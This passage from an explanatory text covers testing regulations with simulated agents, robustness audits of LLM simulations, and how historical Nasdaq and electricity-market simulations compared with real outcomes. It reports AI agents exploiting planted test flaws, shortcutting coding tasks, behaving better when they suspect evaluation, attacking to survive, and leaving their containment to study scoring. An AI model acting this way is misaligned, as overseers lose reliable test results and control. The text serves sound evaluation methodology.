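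A better human stress test would pay players to defeat the rule's purpose. Players could read the full rule, share ideas and return over several days, and some would be accountants or lawyers. Researchers could then add any new strategies to the simulation and retrain the agents. They should also keep games with very low output unless they can confirm a technical fault, because a player in one of those games may have found a way to defeat the rule.

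## How far results depend on the simulation itself

Testing a rule on people is slow and expensive, so researchers never check most simulated results that way. A faster, cheaper check is to change parts of the simulation that have nothing to do with the rule and see whether the result changes. If an exploit disappears when someone rewrites the agents' descriptions as a list, the result depends on the descriptions as well as the rule.

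### Changes that should not matter

In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), Ye, Cao and colleagues made changes like this in two simulations, using four language models. They extended the work in a larger study, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026).

The first simulation is a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players earn 3 points if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns 0. The researchers told each agent that it was strategic and wanted the highest payoff, and they formatted this description as prose, a bullet list or a table. Two GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2% of the time with the prose version and 23.0% with the bullet list.

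The researchers also varied how they described the game and presented the record of past rounds. The table gives the largest change in cooperation, in percentage points, when two copies of a model played each other.

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek v3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout of the agent's description | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Description of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
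| Format of the record | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

Chance could explain Gemini's figures in the last two rows, and Claude's and DeepSeek's in the last row. The change in the middle row is also less neutral than the others, because one version called the two moves "cooperate fairly" and "exploit".

Layout even determined whether agents exploited an opponent programmed always to cooperate. Against this opponent, a player earns 3 points a round by cooperating and 5 by defecting, so it can gain at most 2 points a round by defecting. GPT-5.2 agents given the table earned 2.00 points a round more than those given the prose. A gap that large is possible only if the agents with the table defected in almost every round and those with the prose in almost none. A tester who used only the prose would have concluded that agents don't exploit unconditional cooperators.

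Interaction can magnify these differences. Switching from prose to bullets moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27.1 points against four pre-programmed opponents, but by 75.2 points when it played a copy of itself. This may be because each defection gives the other player a reason to defect next. The effect also grew for Claude and Gemini but shrank for DeepSeek. Testers therefore need to measure prompt sensitivity in the full simulation, because testing a single agent can overstate or understate it.

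In the second simulation, 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation post and reply on a social network. When Ye and colleagues started with a network that had slightly more links between like-minded agents, interactions within the same camp rose from a minority (46.2%) to a majority (54.2%).

The two papers report different effects for some of the other changes. In the first, showing GPT-5.2 agents more posts raised a measure of like-minded interaction by 0.030, and making agents active more often had no significant effect. In the second, changing the number of posts shifted the measure by only 0.001, and changing the activity rate shifted it by 0.068. A single check that finds no effect is therefore weak evidence that a design choice does not affect the results.

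The choice of model can change whether a rule appears to work. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) used a supply-chain game, in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory order stock from one another, to test whether orders fluctuate less when everyone can see everyone's inventory. The expected effect appeared with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, but not with the more capable GPT-4 or with the Llama and Qwen models. A regulator considering a disclosure rule would therefore have got a different answer depending on the model.

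The order in which agents act also affects results. In *Everyone Contributes!* (2025), three models answered questions in turn, and the same team scored from 48% to 78% on a general-knowledge test, depending on the models' order. Chupilkin recommends varying the sequence of moves and the flow of information as a standard check on any simulated society.

The order in which options are listed can bias a result. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) acknowledges that its main experiment always labelled the options A and B and listed A first. A was the cooperative option in all four games, so a model that tends to pick the first option would have looked cooperative in every one. Making A the uncooperative option in half the runs would have revealed this bias.

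Wording meant to be neutral can also affect results. Shen and colleagues ran a three-person version of the GovSim fishery. In 11 of 12 comparisons, agents told that their relations were neutral managed the fish worse than agents told nothing about their relations.

### Matching the claim to the checks

Ye and colleagues organise such checks in a scheme called TRAILS, which covers three levels of a simulation:

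- The agent level includes the model, its goals and its memory.
- The interaction level includes who moves when, what they can see and which actions they have.
- The system level includes the network, the institutions and the size of the population.

TRAILS separately lists changes in presentation, such as layout, wording and the order of instructions.

Their central claim is that conclusions should be no stronger than the robustness checks behind them. A study that only suggests a hypothesis needs modest checks, one that explains why something happens needs more, and one that advises on policy, such as a simulation meant to help a ministry choose a quota, needs the most.

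An obvious objection to testing many versions of a simulation is the number of runs required. Three layouts, four models, two move orders and two memory formats make 48 versions, or 1,440 runs at 30 runs each. Ye and colleagues reply that researchers can concentrate on the choices most likely to affect their claim and report which ones they left unchecked, but they also say that nobody can tell which choices matter without checking. A sensible compromise is to run many versions a few times each, then add runs where the results differ.

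In a stress test, an exploit needs to turn up in only one of 48 versions to count, but the claim that agents found none has to hold in all 48.

### Wording that invites exploitation

Some prompts make finding a way around the rules part of the agent's task. Mouzouni (2026), in *Mapping the Exploitation Surface*, measured the effect of such wording in about 10,000 trials with seven models. Each agent had to write a short program that passed five tests, but the test software had a planted flaw that let an agent get full marks without solving the task. Every prompt told the agent to respect all rules, and the 37 versions of the prompt differed in one other sentence.

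With a plain prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 exploited the flaw in 0–2% of trials. The rate rose to 38–40% when the prompt called the task a puzzle, 32–34% when it described a hacking contest, 22% when it mentioned hidden surprises, and 18% when it included an instruction to check for hidden files. The last increase was not statistically significant after correction for the number of sentences tested, although three other models showed a similar rise.

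Claude's rate of exploiting the flaw stayed at 0–2% under bonuses, threats of dismissal, deadlines, flattery and assurances that nothing was at stake. GPT-4.1 never exploited it in 1,850 trials.

The results for bonuses and threats rule out only large effects. With no exploits in 50 trials, the true rate could still be as high as 7%. The counting method also flags any command that contains a suspicious word, so it can miss a disguised exploit or count an agent that read the hidden file but didn't use it.

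Still, the findings suggest that promising a language model more money may not turn it into an adversary. The AI Economist's workers differed because training shifted their behaviour towards whatever earned more utility. Shi, Frantz and colleagues (2025) reached a related conclusion with simulated farmers in *LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems*. Describing the farmers as rational or altruistic in prompts shaped their behaviour less effectively than changing the payoffs in a formal game and letting an algorithm solve it.

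Testers should therefore run both kinds of prompt and report the results separately, because a combined figure would not describe either one. A plain prompt gives some idea of how often an ordinary user would exploit a rule, while a prompt that asks for loopholes shows what a determined user could find.

### Bugs that look like loopholes

Training rewards an agent for anything that raises its score, including exploiting a fault in the simulation. *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019) describes a well-known case. Agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable boxes, and the hiders learned to build shelters. The seekers then learned to climb onto a box and ride it over the shelter wall. This worked because the program let an agent hold a box and propel itself while standing on it.

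Agents can gain just as much from faults in how a program handles data. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of such stories by Lehman, Clune and colleagues, describes a tournament of noughts and crosses on an unlimited board. One program learned to place its mark extremely far away. Opposing programs ran out of memory trying to represent the enormous board, crashed and lost by default. The move was legal, but it would have achieved nothing in a game on paper.

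Coding agents also look for ways around a test's set-up. In *Shortcutting the Fix* (2026), agents with internet access and an ordinary prompt tried to find a repair already published online, instead of writing their own, in up to 74.6% of runs. Without internet access, they searched the project's local version history in up to 60.9% of runs, but none of those searches succeeded.

To find out whether an exploit depends on a bug, a second team can build the rule again in a separate program, working from the legal text, and replay the exploit move by move. It isn't enough to release new agents in the second program and wait for them to find the same trick, because their behaviour may differ for other reasons. Shi and colleagues simulated irrigation and fishing in Central Asia's Amu Darya basin with four methods:

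- farmers who followed hand-written rules
- farmers run by a language model
- farmers run by a language model that played simplified games, which another model had extracted from a description of the basin
- farmers whose choices came from an algorithm that solved games refined by an expert

The four methods produced very different patterns of collective behaviour. They all used the same code for the river, crops and fish, so a mistake in that code would have affected all four.

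Testers can also change a technical setting that isn't part of the rule, such as the length of a time step. If a trick works only at one value of that setting, it probably relies on a bug in the simulation.

The other approach is for an expert to trace the exploit, clause by clause, through the real text and the responsible office's procedures. This can take hours for one exploit, but it also catches mistakes that two programming teams share, such as the same misreading of a definition. If the institution runs on software, the expert should check that too, since a tax office's software can have its own exploitable bugs.

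### Strategies that the scorer does not recognise

A scorer that accepts only a particular answer can mark a legitimate discovery as an error. When Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it described a case from τ²-bench, a benchmark that tests AI customer-service agents. A customer of a simulated airline wanted to change a basic economy flight. The airline's written policy did not allow this, so the benchmark counted only a refusal as correct. But the policy let customers upgrade their cabin, and tickets in the higher cabin could be changed. Claude proposed upgrading first and then changing the flight, which the benchmark marked as a failure.

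It was a successful test of the policy. The airline can lose money even though the customer pays for the upgrade. Suppose a changeable ticket costs $40 more and one passenger in ten needs to change. Passengers who know the trick can buy the cheaper ticket and upgrade only if their plans change, so the airline collects an average of $4 from each of them, including those who would have paid $40 in advance for flexibility. An airline that looked only at the benchmark score would have blamed the assistant and left the policy unchanged.

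Scoring the consequences of a strategy reduces this problem. A simulated airline could track revenue, and a simulated fishery could track the remaining fish, whatever strategy the agents used. Some studies, including SocioHack, use a language model as a judge, but such judges are least reliable in unclear cases. *Shortcutting the Fix* used three judges, which mostly agreed when agents had plainly exploited the set-up or plainly hadn't. When agents had no internet access, the judges disagreed in up to about a quarter of runs about whether an exploit had succeeded. People should review the disputed runs first, because a new kind of exploit is likely to be among them.

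### Agents that suspect a test

A language model may behave better in a simulation because it recognises that it is in one. Needham, Edkins and colleagues tested this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). Given one transcript from a test and one from real use, Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline.

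In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues found causal evidence that OpenAI models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when they were aware of being evaluated. Newer models have replaced those in both studies and may be better at spotting tests.

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) provides weaker evidence from a simulated society. Masumori and Ikegami put two agents next to each other with little energy and no food, and each could kill the other to take its energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials with the standard prompt and 16.7% with a prompt that presented the situation as a game. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, so each prompt was probably tested in six trials, with five attacks under the standard prompt and one under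 the game prompt. If the prompt made no difference, a gap at least that large would still appear in about 8% of such comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half the trials with either prompt.

If agents show more restraint when they suspect a test, a rule could look safer than it is. Suppose an agent uses a loophole in 20% of runs when it believes the situation is real and in 2% when it suspects a test, and it suspects a test in 90% of runs. It then uses the loophole in only 3.8% of runs overall, and there is about a 14% chance that it never does so in 50 runs. If the agent never suspected a test, that chance would be about one in 70,000.

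The bias can also go the other way. In Mouzouni's trials, calling a task a puzzle increased exploitation, while telling agents that they were in a test environment had no detectable effect. However, the exploitation rate in those test-environment trials was already close to zero, so a decrease would have been hard to detect.

Testers can make the scenario more realistic, read the agents' reasoning for signs that they suspect a test, and compare runs with and without such signs. These precautions are incomplete because an agent may not write down what it suspects. Testers can also ask the model directly to search for loopholes, as a real adversary with the same model would. The results then depend less on whether the model believes the scenario. The model could still hold back on purpose, and testers can check for this by planting a loophole that it should be able to find. Agents trained from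 scratch by reinforcement learning, such as the AI Economist's workers, avoid this problem because they have no concept of a test.

### A checklist for an invented cod quota

Imagine a rule that lets each of 20 licensed boats land up to 10 tons of cod a month. Its purpose is to stop the fleet from killing more than 200 tons. Language-model skippers decide how much to catch, which fish to keep and where to sell them, and one model with a prose description has produced 30 clean runs. The testers could then work through these steps, with invented results:

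1. **Write down the claim and choose a measure.** The claim is that no skipper can profit by killing more than 10 tons a month. The testers measure the cod left in the sea, because landing records leave out fish that skippers throw back dead.
2. **Vary what should not matter.** Three layouts, two orders of options and three models make 18 versions, with 30 runs each. In one version, skippers in 11 runs catch 14 tons, keep the most valuable 10 and discard the rest. The claim is now false as far as the simulation goes, however clean the other 17 versions are.
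3. **Ask for loopholes.** With a prompt that invites the search, a skipper discovers that it can unload 0.9 tons at a time. The program rounds each landing down to a whole ton and records nothing.
4. **Replay the exploits in a second program.** Another team writes it from the regulation. Discarding fish still pays, but unloading in small batches does not, because this program records kilograms.
5. **Trace them through the real rule.** A fisheries lawyer confirms that the quota covers only landed fish, so discarding is a loophole. A port inspector confirms that the scales record kilograms, so the rounding trick is a false alarm. If the port really did round down, it would be a loophole too.
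6. **Read the runs that the scorer cannot explain.** In one run, the stock falls by 12 tons more than landings and discards account for. The transcript shows a skipper selling cod to a foreign ship at sea, which the program had recorded as a bad month's fishing.
7. **Look for suspicion.** Skippers whose reasoning mentions a simulation discard fish much less often than the rest. The testers stop counting clean runs from those skippers as evidence for the rule.
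8. **Amend the rule and start again.** The new quota counts every cod caught, including discards and sales at sea. If all 540 new runs are clean, and so are the runs that ask for loopholes, the testers can report that three named models found no profitable way past the amended quota in 18 versions of the simulation. They should add that no skipper could bribe an inspector, switch off a camera or register a second boat.

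## Real institutions that were simulated: predictions and outcomes

Testers can check a simulation's predictions only against a rule that was used in practice. Revising an imaginary cod quota until no run shows a problem doesn't establish whether the simulation predicts real outcomes. Two reforms from March 2001 make such a check possible. Researchers simulated the US stock market Nasdaq before it began quoting prices in cents, and the electricity market of England and Wales before it changed its trading rules. Their agents were much simpler than today's language models, but at least some agents in each simulation could learn.

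### Nasdaq's one-cent tick

A tick is the smallest amount by which a share price can change. In 2001 Nasdaq cut its tick from a sixteenth of a dollar (6.25 cents) to one cent. Smaller ticks let dealers compete more closely on price, but they also make it cheaper to exploit other people's orders.

Suppose a pension fund offers to buy 10,000 shares at $20. The market fills the highest bid first, so a trader can bid one tick more and buy 1,000 shares ahead of the fund. If the price then rises, the trader profits. If it looks likely to fall, the trader can sell the shares to the fund at $20 and lose only one tick per share, as long as the fund's offer still stands. The total loss is $62.50 with the old tick of 6.25 cents and $10 with the new one-cent tick. Filling the best price first is meant to reward traders who offer others a better deal, but with a one-cent tick the improvement can be very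 small.

*An Agent-based Model of the Nasdaq Stock Market* (Outkin, 2012) describes a simulation that Outkin and colleagues built at the company BiosGroup to forecast the effects of the change. The simulated market has one stock, whose true value moves at random. Investors see an imprecise version of that value, and dealers can learn more by watching the flow of orders. The team reconstructed some dealers' strategies from Nasdaq's audit records, which identify the dealer behind each trade. Other agents used reinforcement learning, and when an agent went bankrupt, the program could introduce a new strategy. Outkin says the learning agents were meant to explore strategies that real traders had not yet discovered.

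| Forecast | Outcome, according to Outkin |
|---|---|
| Prices will reflect information less well | Strong but indirect evidence for this |
| Trading volume will rise, by anything from 15% to 600% | None given |
| The effect on investors' wealth may be unclear | Not all types of investor benefited |
| Dealers' strategies will shift abruptly | Clear support |
| Gaps between buying and selling prices may cluster more often | Significant clustering of quotes |
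| Parasitic strategies may work better | More stepping ahead of customers' orders |

The last forecast is the most relevant to a stress test because it includes both a kind of exploit and the change that would encourage it. Outkin considers stepping ahead of customers, as in the pension fund example, a sign of parasitic trading. He also points to the later spread of high-frequency trading, which he attributes only partly to the smaller tick.

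None of the six forecasts clearly failed, but the record is less impressive than that suggests. Three of them say only that something "may" happen, and a forecast of an unclear effect is very hard to get wrong. Dealers' strategies had already shifted after an earlier tick cut in 1997, so the forecast about them did not depend on the simulation alone. Outkin is also judging his own model, as he did in a longer comparison, Darley and Outkin (2007), in *Validation*.

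Later research suggests that the effect of a smaller tick depends on the share. *Tick Size, Trading Strategies and Market Quality* (Werner, Rindi and colleagues, 2022) tested a mathematical model on more recent tick cuts in Japan and the US. It found that for thinly traded shares, a smaller tick makes it easier to undercut other traders, which worsens market quality but raises volume. For heavily traded shares, volume falls and the gap between buying and selling prices narrows. The forecast of higher volume for all shares would therefore be right for some and wrong for others. A simulation with one share can still be useful, but a regulator would need to calibrate and run it separately for different types of share.

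### A new electricity market

Until March 2001, power stations in England and Wales sold almost all their electricity through the Pool, a compulsory daily auction that paid them all the same price. The regulator, Ofgem, believed some companies had manipulated the Pool. The New Electricity Trading Arrangements (NETA) replaced it with private contracts between generators, which own power stations, and suppliers, which sell electricity to homes and businesses.

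Under NETA's original rules, companies could trade until three and a half hours before delivery. They then told the grid operator how much electricity they expected to produce or use, and the operator bought or sold electricity to keep the system in balance. A company that ended up short had to buy the missing electricity at the "buy price", usually well above the market price. A company with too much received the "sell price" for the excess, usually well below the market price.

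*Agent-based simulation* (Bunn and Oliveira, 2001) modelled this market with 80 power stations, 24 generators and 13 suppliers. Each agent learned how far above or below the latest market price to bid, choosing from ten mark-ups for each type of trade. After every simulated day, it updated its estimates of how profitable each mark-up was and how often others accepted it, giving the newest result half the weight. It used the best mark-up 75% of the time, the second best 19%, and each lower-ranked one a quarter as often as the one above it.

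The table compares the simulation with NETA's first year, as recorded in Ofgem's *The review of the first year of NETA* (2002). The simulated figures are shares of the electricity traded in the main market, and the real ones are shares of demand. The two middle columns differ in how much suppliers misjudged their customers' demand.

| | Simulation, 5% error | Simulation, 10% error | First year |
|---|---|---|---|
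| Grid operator's purchases and sales | 2.2% | 3.7% | about 2% |
| Companies' shortfalls and surpluses | 5.4% | 11.3% | about 2.7% |

The simulation predicted the operator's trades fairly closely if suppliers' errors were small. It predicted at least twice as much imbalance as companies actually had, assuming that Ofgem's total covers both shortfalls and surpluses. One likely reason is that simulated companies traded only once for each hour, while real companies could correct their positions as delivery approached.

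The simulation also produced a wide gap between the buy and sell prices, with the market price in between. The real gap averaged £70 per megawatt-hour (MWh) in April 2001. This success is less informative, because NETA's designers had intended the gap as a penalty for imbalance.

By the end of the first year, the gap had fallen to £17. Ofgem attributes this to both growing experience and changes to the rules. In September 2001, for example, it stopped the operator's very short emergency trades from affecting the imbalance prices. Companies and others proposed 72 rule changes in the first year, so the later data come from a market somewhat different from the one Bunn and Oliveira modelled.

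Their paper also reports that simulated off-peak prices were close to those in NETA's early months. This comparison must have been written after the launch, so it isn't a forecast. But the model itself predates the launch, because Ofgem cited its results in November 2000.

### Price spikes that did not arrive

On the simulated winter day, market prices in the two busiest hours reached £319 and £509 per MWh, although the most expensive station needed to meet demand cost less than £16 per MWh to run. Bunn and Oliveira concluded that once demand passed about 85% of available capacity, only the regulator could stop prices from rising without limit. In reality, the price of annual contracts for peak hours fell by 27% during NETA's first year. These contracts average prices over many hours, so there could still have been a few short spikes, but there is no sign of a sharp general rise in peak prices.

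The encoding probably made the spikes worse. The model had no price ceiling, and each day a generator could ask for up to 15% more than the previous day's price. If buyers kept accepting, 25 such increases would turn £15 into about £494. Suppliers also had to use one mark-up for all 24 hours, so they couldn't bid low in only the two expensive hours. Prices in those two hours never settled, and Bunn and Oliveira left them out of the rest of their analysis.

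The real market also had more spare capacity than the simulated one. According to the National Audit Office's *The New Electricity Trading Arrangements in England and Wales* (2003), capacity exceeded expected demand by at least 20%, so demand was at most 83% of capacity. At that level, the model predicts high but not explosive mark-ups. The comparison is rough because the simulation counted only stations available on the day. The National Audit Office adds that cheaper fuel and stronger competition helped to bring prices down, so the fall in prices doesn't refute the warning about scarce capacity.

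### Suppliers who did the opposite

Another forecast concerned how much electricity suppliers should buy in advance. When all the simulated suppliers bought 85% of their expected demand, their off-peak profit rose by £1.69 per MWh compared with buying 100%. When they all bought 115%, it fell by £12.58. Bunn and Oliveira explained that the market price drops if every supplier buys less in advance, and warned that suppliers could use this to gain power over generators.

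Real suppliers typically bought too much, which left the operator with a surplus. In the first year, 96% of its 3,293 advance contracts were sales.

The first year's prices show why suppliers acted this way. Day-ahead electricity averaged £17.78 per MWh and the sell price averaged £9.20, so each surplus MWh cost a supplier about £8.58. Monthly buy prices averaged £37.82, so each missing MWh cost about £20. With these costs and uncertain demand, a supplier does best to buy enough to avoid a shortfall about 70% of the time. Buying less pays only if many suppliers do it together, because a small supplier acting alone barely moves the market price and still risks a shortfall.

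The simulated suppliers could not discover this because Bunn and Oliveira set the share bought in advance for all of them at once. They acknowledge that letting the agents choose would have been better. The mismatch therefore came from the choices available to the agents, and a more capable learning program would not have helped.

The payoffs also left out important risks. Bunn and Oliveira predicted that NETA would be riskier for suppliers than for generators. The prediction was right about imbalances, which were larger for suppliers during most of the year. But low prices put some generators in serious financial trouble, especially those with large debts or expensive fuel. The government offered up to £650 million in credit to British Energy, which produced up to a fifth of the market's electricity. Ofgem (2003) recorded that TXU Europe, another of the simulated generators, went into administration.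 The model's companies had no debts and repeated the same day, so none could go bankrupt.

### Two companies that refused a licence condition

Before NETA began, Ofgem also wanted the larger generators' licences to forbid abuse of substantial market power. Six groups of companies agreed, but AES and British Energy refused. The dispute went to the Competition Commission, a public body that investigated markets and mergers.

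Ofgem argued in *The importance of the Market Abuse Licence Condition* (2000) that no list of forbidden tricks could be complete, because companies had spent ten years inventing new ways to exploit the Pool's technical rules. It also said that closing each loophole after its discovery would allow companies "one free hit".

A generating company can abuse market power by shutting a power station so that scarcity raises the price paid to its other stations. AES owned about 4,600 megawatts (MW) of capacity. If it earned £5 on each MWh, shutting a 645 MW unit would cost it £3,225 an hour. To recover this, it would need the price to rise by about 82 pence per MWh, assuming all its other stations were running. Other generators would benefit from the same rise at no cost, so withholding capacity becomes more attractive if several companies do it together.

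*Evaluating individual market power in electricity markets via agent-based simulation* (Bunn and Oliveira, 2003) tested this for the inquiry in 12 simulated situations. In the largest plans, AES shut a 645 MW unit and British Energy a 480 MW one, and each also kept some capacity back for the balancing market. Each company gained significantly only when both acted together.

This is only weak evidence that each company was harmless alone. The estimated gains from shutting a unit were positive for both companies, and 12 situations may have been too few to distinguish them from chance. Bunn and Oliveira also decided in advance how much the companies would withhold, so the agents could not search for a more profitable amount or time of day. They conclude that AES alone could not significantly affect the market price, but the price rose significantly in their own test when AES shut the unit.

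They also warn of a possible error in the other direction. Companies in the model could learn to coordinate while demand and costs stayed the same each day, and real companies can't rely on such stable conditions.

Ofgem cited the simulations as confirmation that companies, including these two, would have the ability and the incentive to abuse the market, especially at peak times and close to delivery. The 2003 paper supports this only partly, because withholding by the two companies had no significant effect on the balancing prices. Ofgem may have relied on earlier results.

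The Competition Commission's *AES and British Energy* (2000) rejected the licence condition. It found too much uncertainty about NETA to expect abuse by either company, and judged that the new system's rules could be changed quickly enough if problems appeared.

Later events did not settle the dispute. Capacity was ample and prices were falling, which made withholding less likely to be profitable, so the lack of a price crisis is weak evidence of what the two companies could have done in a tighter market. The National Audit Office concluded that NETA had reduced the risk of manipulation but not eliminated it. In 2009 Ofgem again proposed a broad condition for all generators. NERA's *Market Power in Electricity Markets* (2009), a consultancy report opposing the idea, describes it as a repeat of earlier mistakes. The proposal shows that Ofgem still saw a gap in its powers, but it doesn't prove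 that anyone had exploited it.

### A trick the model could not represent

Ofgem's submission to the inquiry describes a loophole that the simulation could not have revealed. Suppose a town needs 500 MW and the power lines can bring in only 400 MW. A local station intends to produce 100 MW anyway, but tells the operator that it will produce nothing and offers to start up at a very high price. The operator has to accept. The station then produces exactly what the operator has paid for, so its statement was technically accurate.

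Bunn and Oliveira's model could not reproduce this trick because it had no transmission network, so no town could be short of power lines. It also assumed that companies always reported their true plans and delivered what they had sold.

Real generators did not always meet the second assumption. In NETA's first year, the grid operator investigated 284 cases in which generators had failed to follow their notified plans, and sent 43 letters reminding them of their obligations. Many of these cases may have been breakdowns rather than deliberate exploits, but they show that the model treated as fixed something that companies could change, whether by accident or on purpose.

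### The cases compared

The table sorts the mismatches by the four conditions for transfer: encoding, action space, payoffs and the adversary's ability.

| | Nasdaq's smaller tick | NETA's trading rules | Withholding by AES and British Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Smallest price step cut to one cent | Private contracts, with penalties for imbalance | Licences without a ban on abusing market power |
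| Adversary modelled | Dealers, some of which could learn | Generators and suppliers that learned mark-ups | Two generators with preset plans to withhold capacity |
| Main forecasts | More parasitic trading and higher volume | Small balancing trades, peak price spikes, and gains if suppliers bought too little | Profit only if both companies withheld |
| What happened | More stepping ahead of orders | Small balancing trades, cheaper peak contracts, and suppliers that bought too much | No clear test, because capacity was ample |
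| Likely source of mismatch or doubt | Encoding: one share stood for a varied market | Encoding: no price ceiling. Action space: suppliers could not choose how much to buy in advance. Payoffs: no debts or bankruptcy | Action space: the researchers chose how much to withhold |

None of these mismatches clearly came from the agents' limited ability, perhaps because ability is hard to judge from outcomes. If a real trader finds an exploit that a simulation missed, researchers can often see whether the model allowed the necessary moves. But to learn whether an agent that was better at searching would have found it, they would have to build one and rerun the test.

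### Agents that leave the test

Real electricity companies could do more than choose mark-ups, the only decision the program allowed simulated companies to make. AES and British Energy refused a rule they disliked, and companies proposed changes to the trading rules.

AI agents that can write and run code may have far more freedom than their testers intend. In August 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, a review of OpenAI agents that had left the setting meant to contain them during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to METR, they seemed to do so mainly to understand how the evaluation was scored. This shows that capable agents may try to influence or understand a test instead of only acting within it. The evaluation was about hacking, however, so it doesn't show that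 an agent playing a taxpayer or a fisher would do the same.

An agent's action space includes everything that its tools and the computer allow, which may be more than the moves its prompt permits. Suppose a simulated fisher is allowed to choose only how much to catch, but can also run code. If it finds the file that records catches and changes a number, an overfished lake may look healthy. Running the test more often would not reveal the problem, because every score would depend on the same file.

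Testers can prevent agents from leaving the test by accepting only a number or a choice from a menu, as Bunn and Oliveira's program did, but this narrows the search. If testers want agents to use open-ended tools, they should keep the scoring program and records on a separate system that the agents can't reach, and check the final state of the simulation independently. They should not count a run in which an agent leaves the test as clean. They should count it as a loophole in the rule only if the same move would work in the real institution.

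Some escapes do have real counterparts. An agent that studies how it is scored resembles a taxpayer who works out which returns the tax office will audit. The simulated Greek firm faced the same chance of an audit whatever it declared, so it had nothing to learn about how auditors choose. If agents in a new simulation try to find out how they are scored, testers should consider whether taxpayers could profit from working out how the tax office chooses audits and, if so, add that option to the model.

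### What the public record leaves out

A rule that fails attracts news reports and inquiries, but if drafters use a simulation to find and close a loophole before the rule takes effect, there is usually nothing to notice.

Counting only visible failures can make simulation look much worse than it was. Suppose regulators simulate 100 draft rules, 30 of which contain a serious loophole. The tests find 20 of the loopholes, and the drafters close them. Adversaries then exploit the other ten. The public sees the ten simulated rules that failed, but not the 20 that were fixed before they could fail.

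Published research can have the opposite bias. Modellers have more reason to revisit a forecast that came true than one that failed, and they usually decide what counts as success. In the Nasdaq case, one of the modellers compared the predictions with the outcomes. The electricity models were the basis of *Agent-Based Modelling of Electricity Market Behaviour*, a case study for the Research Excellence Framework, the UK's national assessment of university research. Universities submit such case studies to show the benefits of their work, so they have little reason to submit a simulation that misled its users.

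Private simulations may never be published. Bunn and Oliveira published their study, which was prompted by a large electricity company's worries about NETA. But another company that found a profitable loophole in a draft rule might prefer to say nothing and wait for the rule to take effect.

A correct warning can also look wrong if people act on it and prevent the harm. If Ofgem had won its licence condition and prices had then stayed low, nobody could have told from prices alone whether the condition had prevented abuse or no company would have tried it anyway.

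Regulators could make the record more useful by publishing a dated forecast before a rule takes effect. The forecast should include the exact draft simulated, the actions available to agents, and the results that would count against it. Regulators should also keep the drafts in which simulations revealed loopholes, and publish them once the loopholes are closed. Simulating old laws, as SocioHack did, collects cases faster, but a language model's training data may already describe how those laws failed.

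A pilot with a comparison group can show a rule's effects more clearly, because changes that affect the whole market, such as a crash, are much less likely to be mistaken for them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later ran such a pilot, in which it widened the tick for some smaller companies' shares and left it unchanged for others. Collver (2017), working at the SEC, simulated that pilot in *An application of agent-based modeling to market structure policy*. A forecast published before a pilot like this would be a much stronger test of a simulation than anything available for Nasdaq or NETA in 2001.
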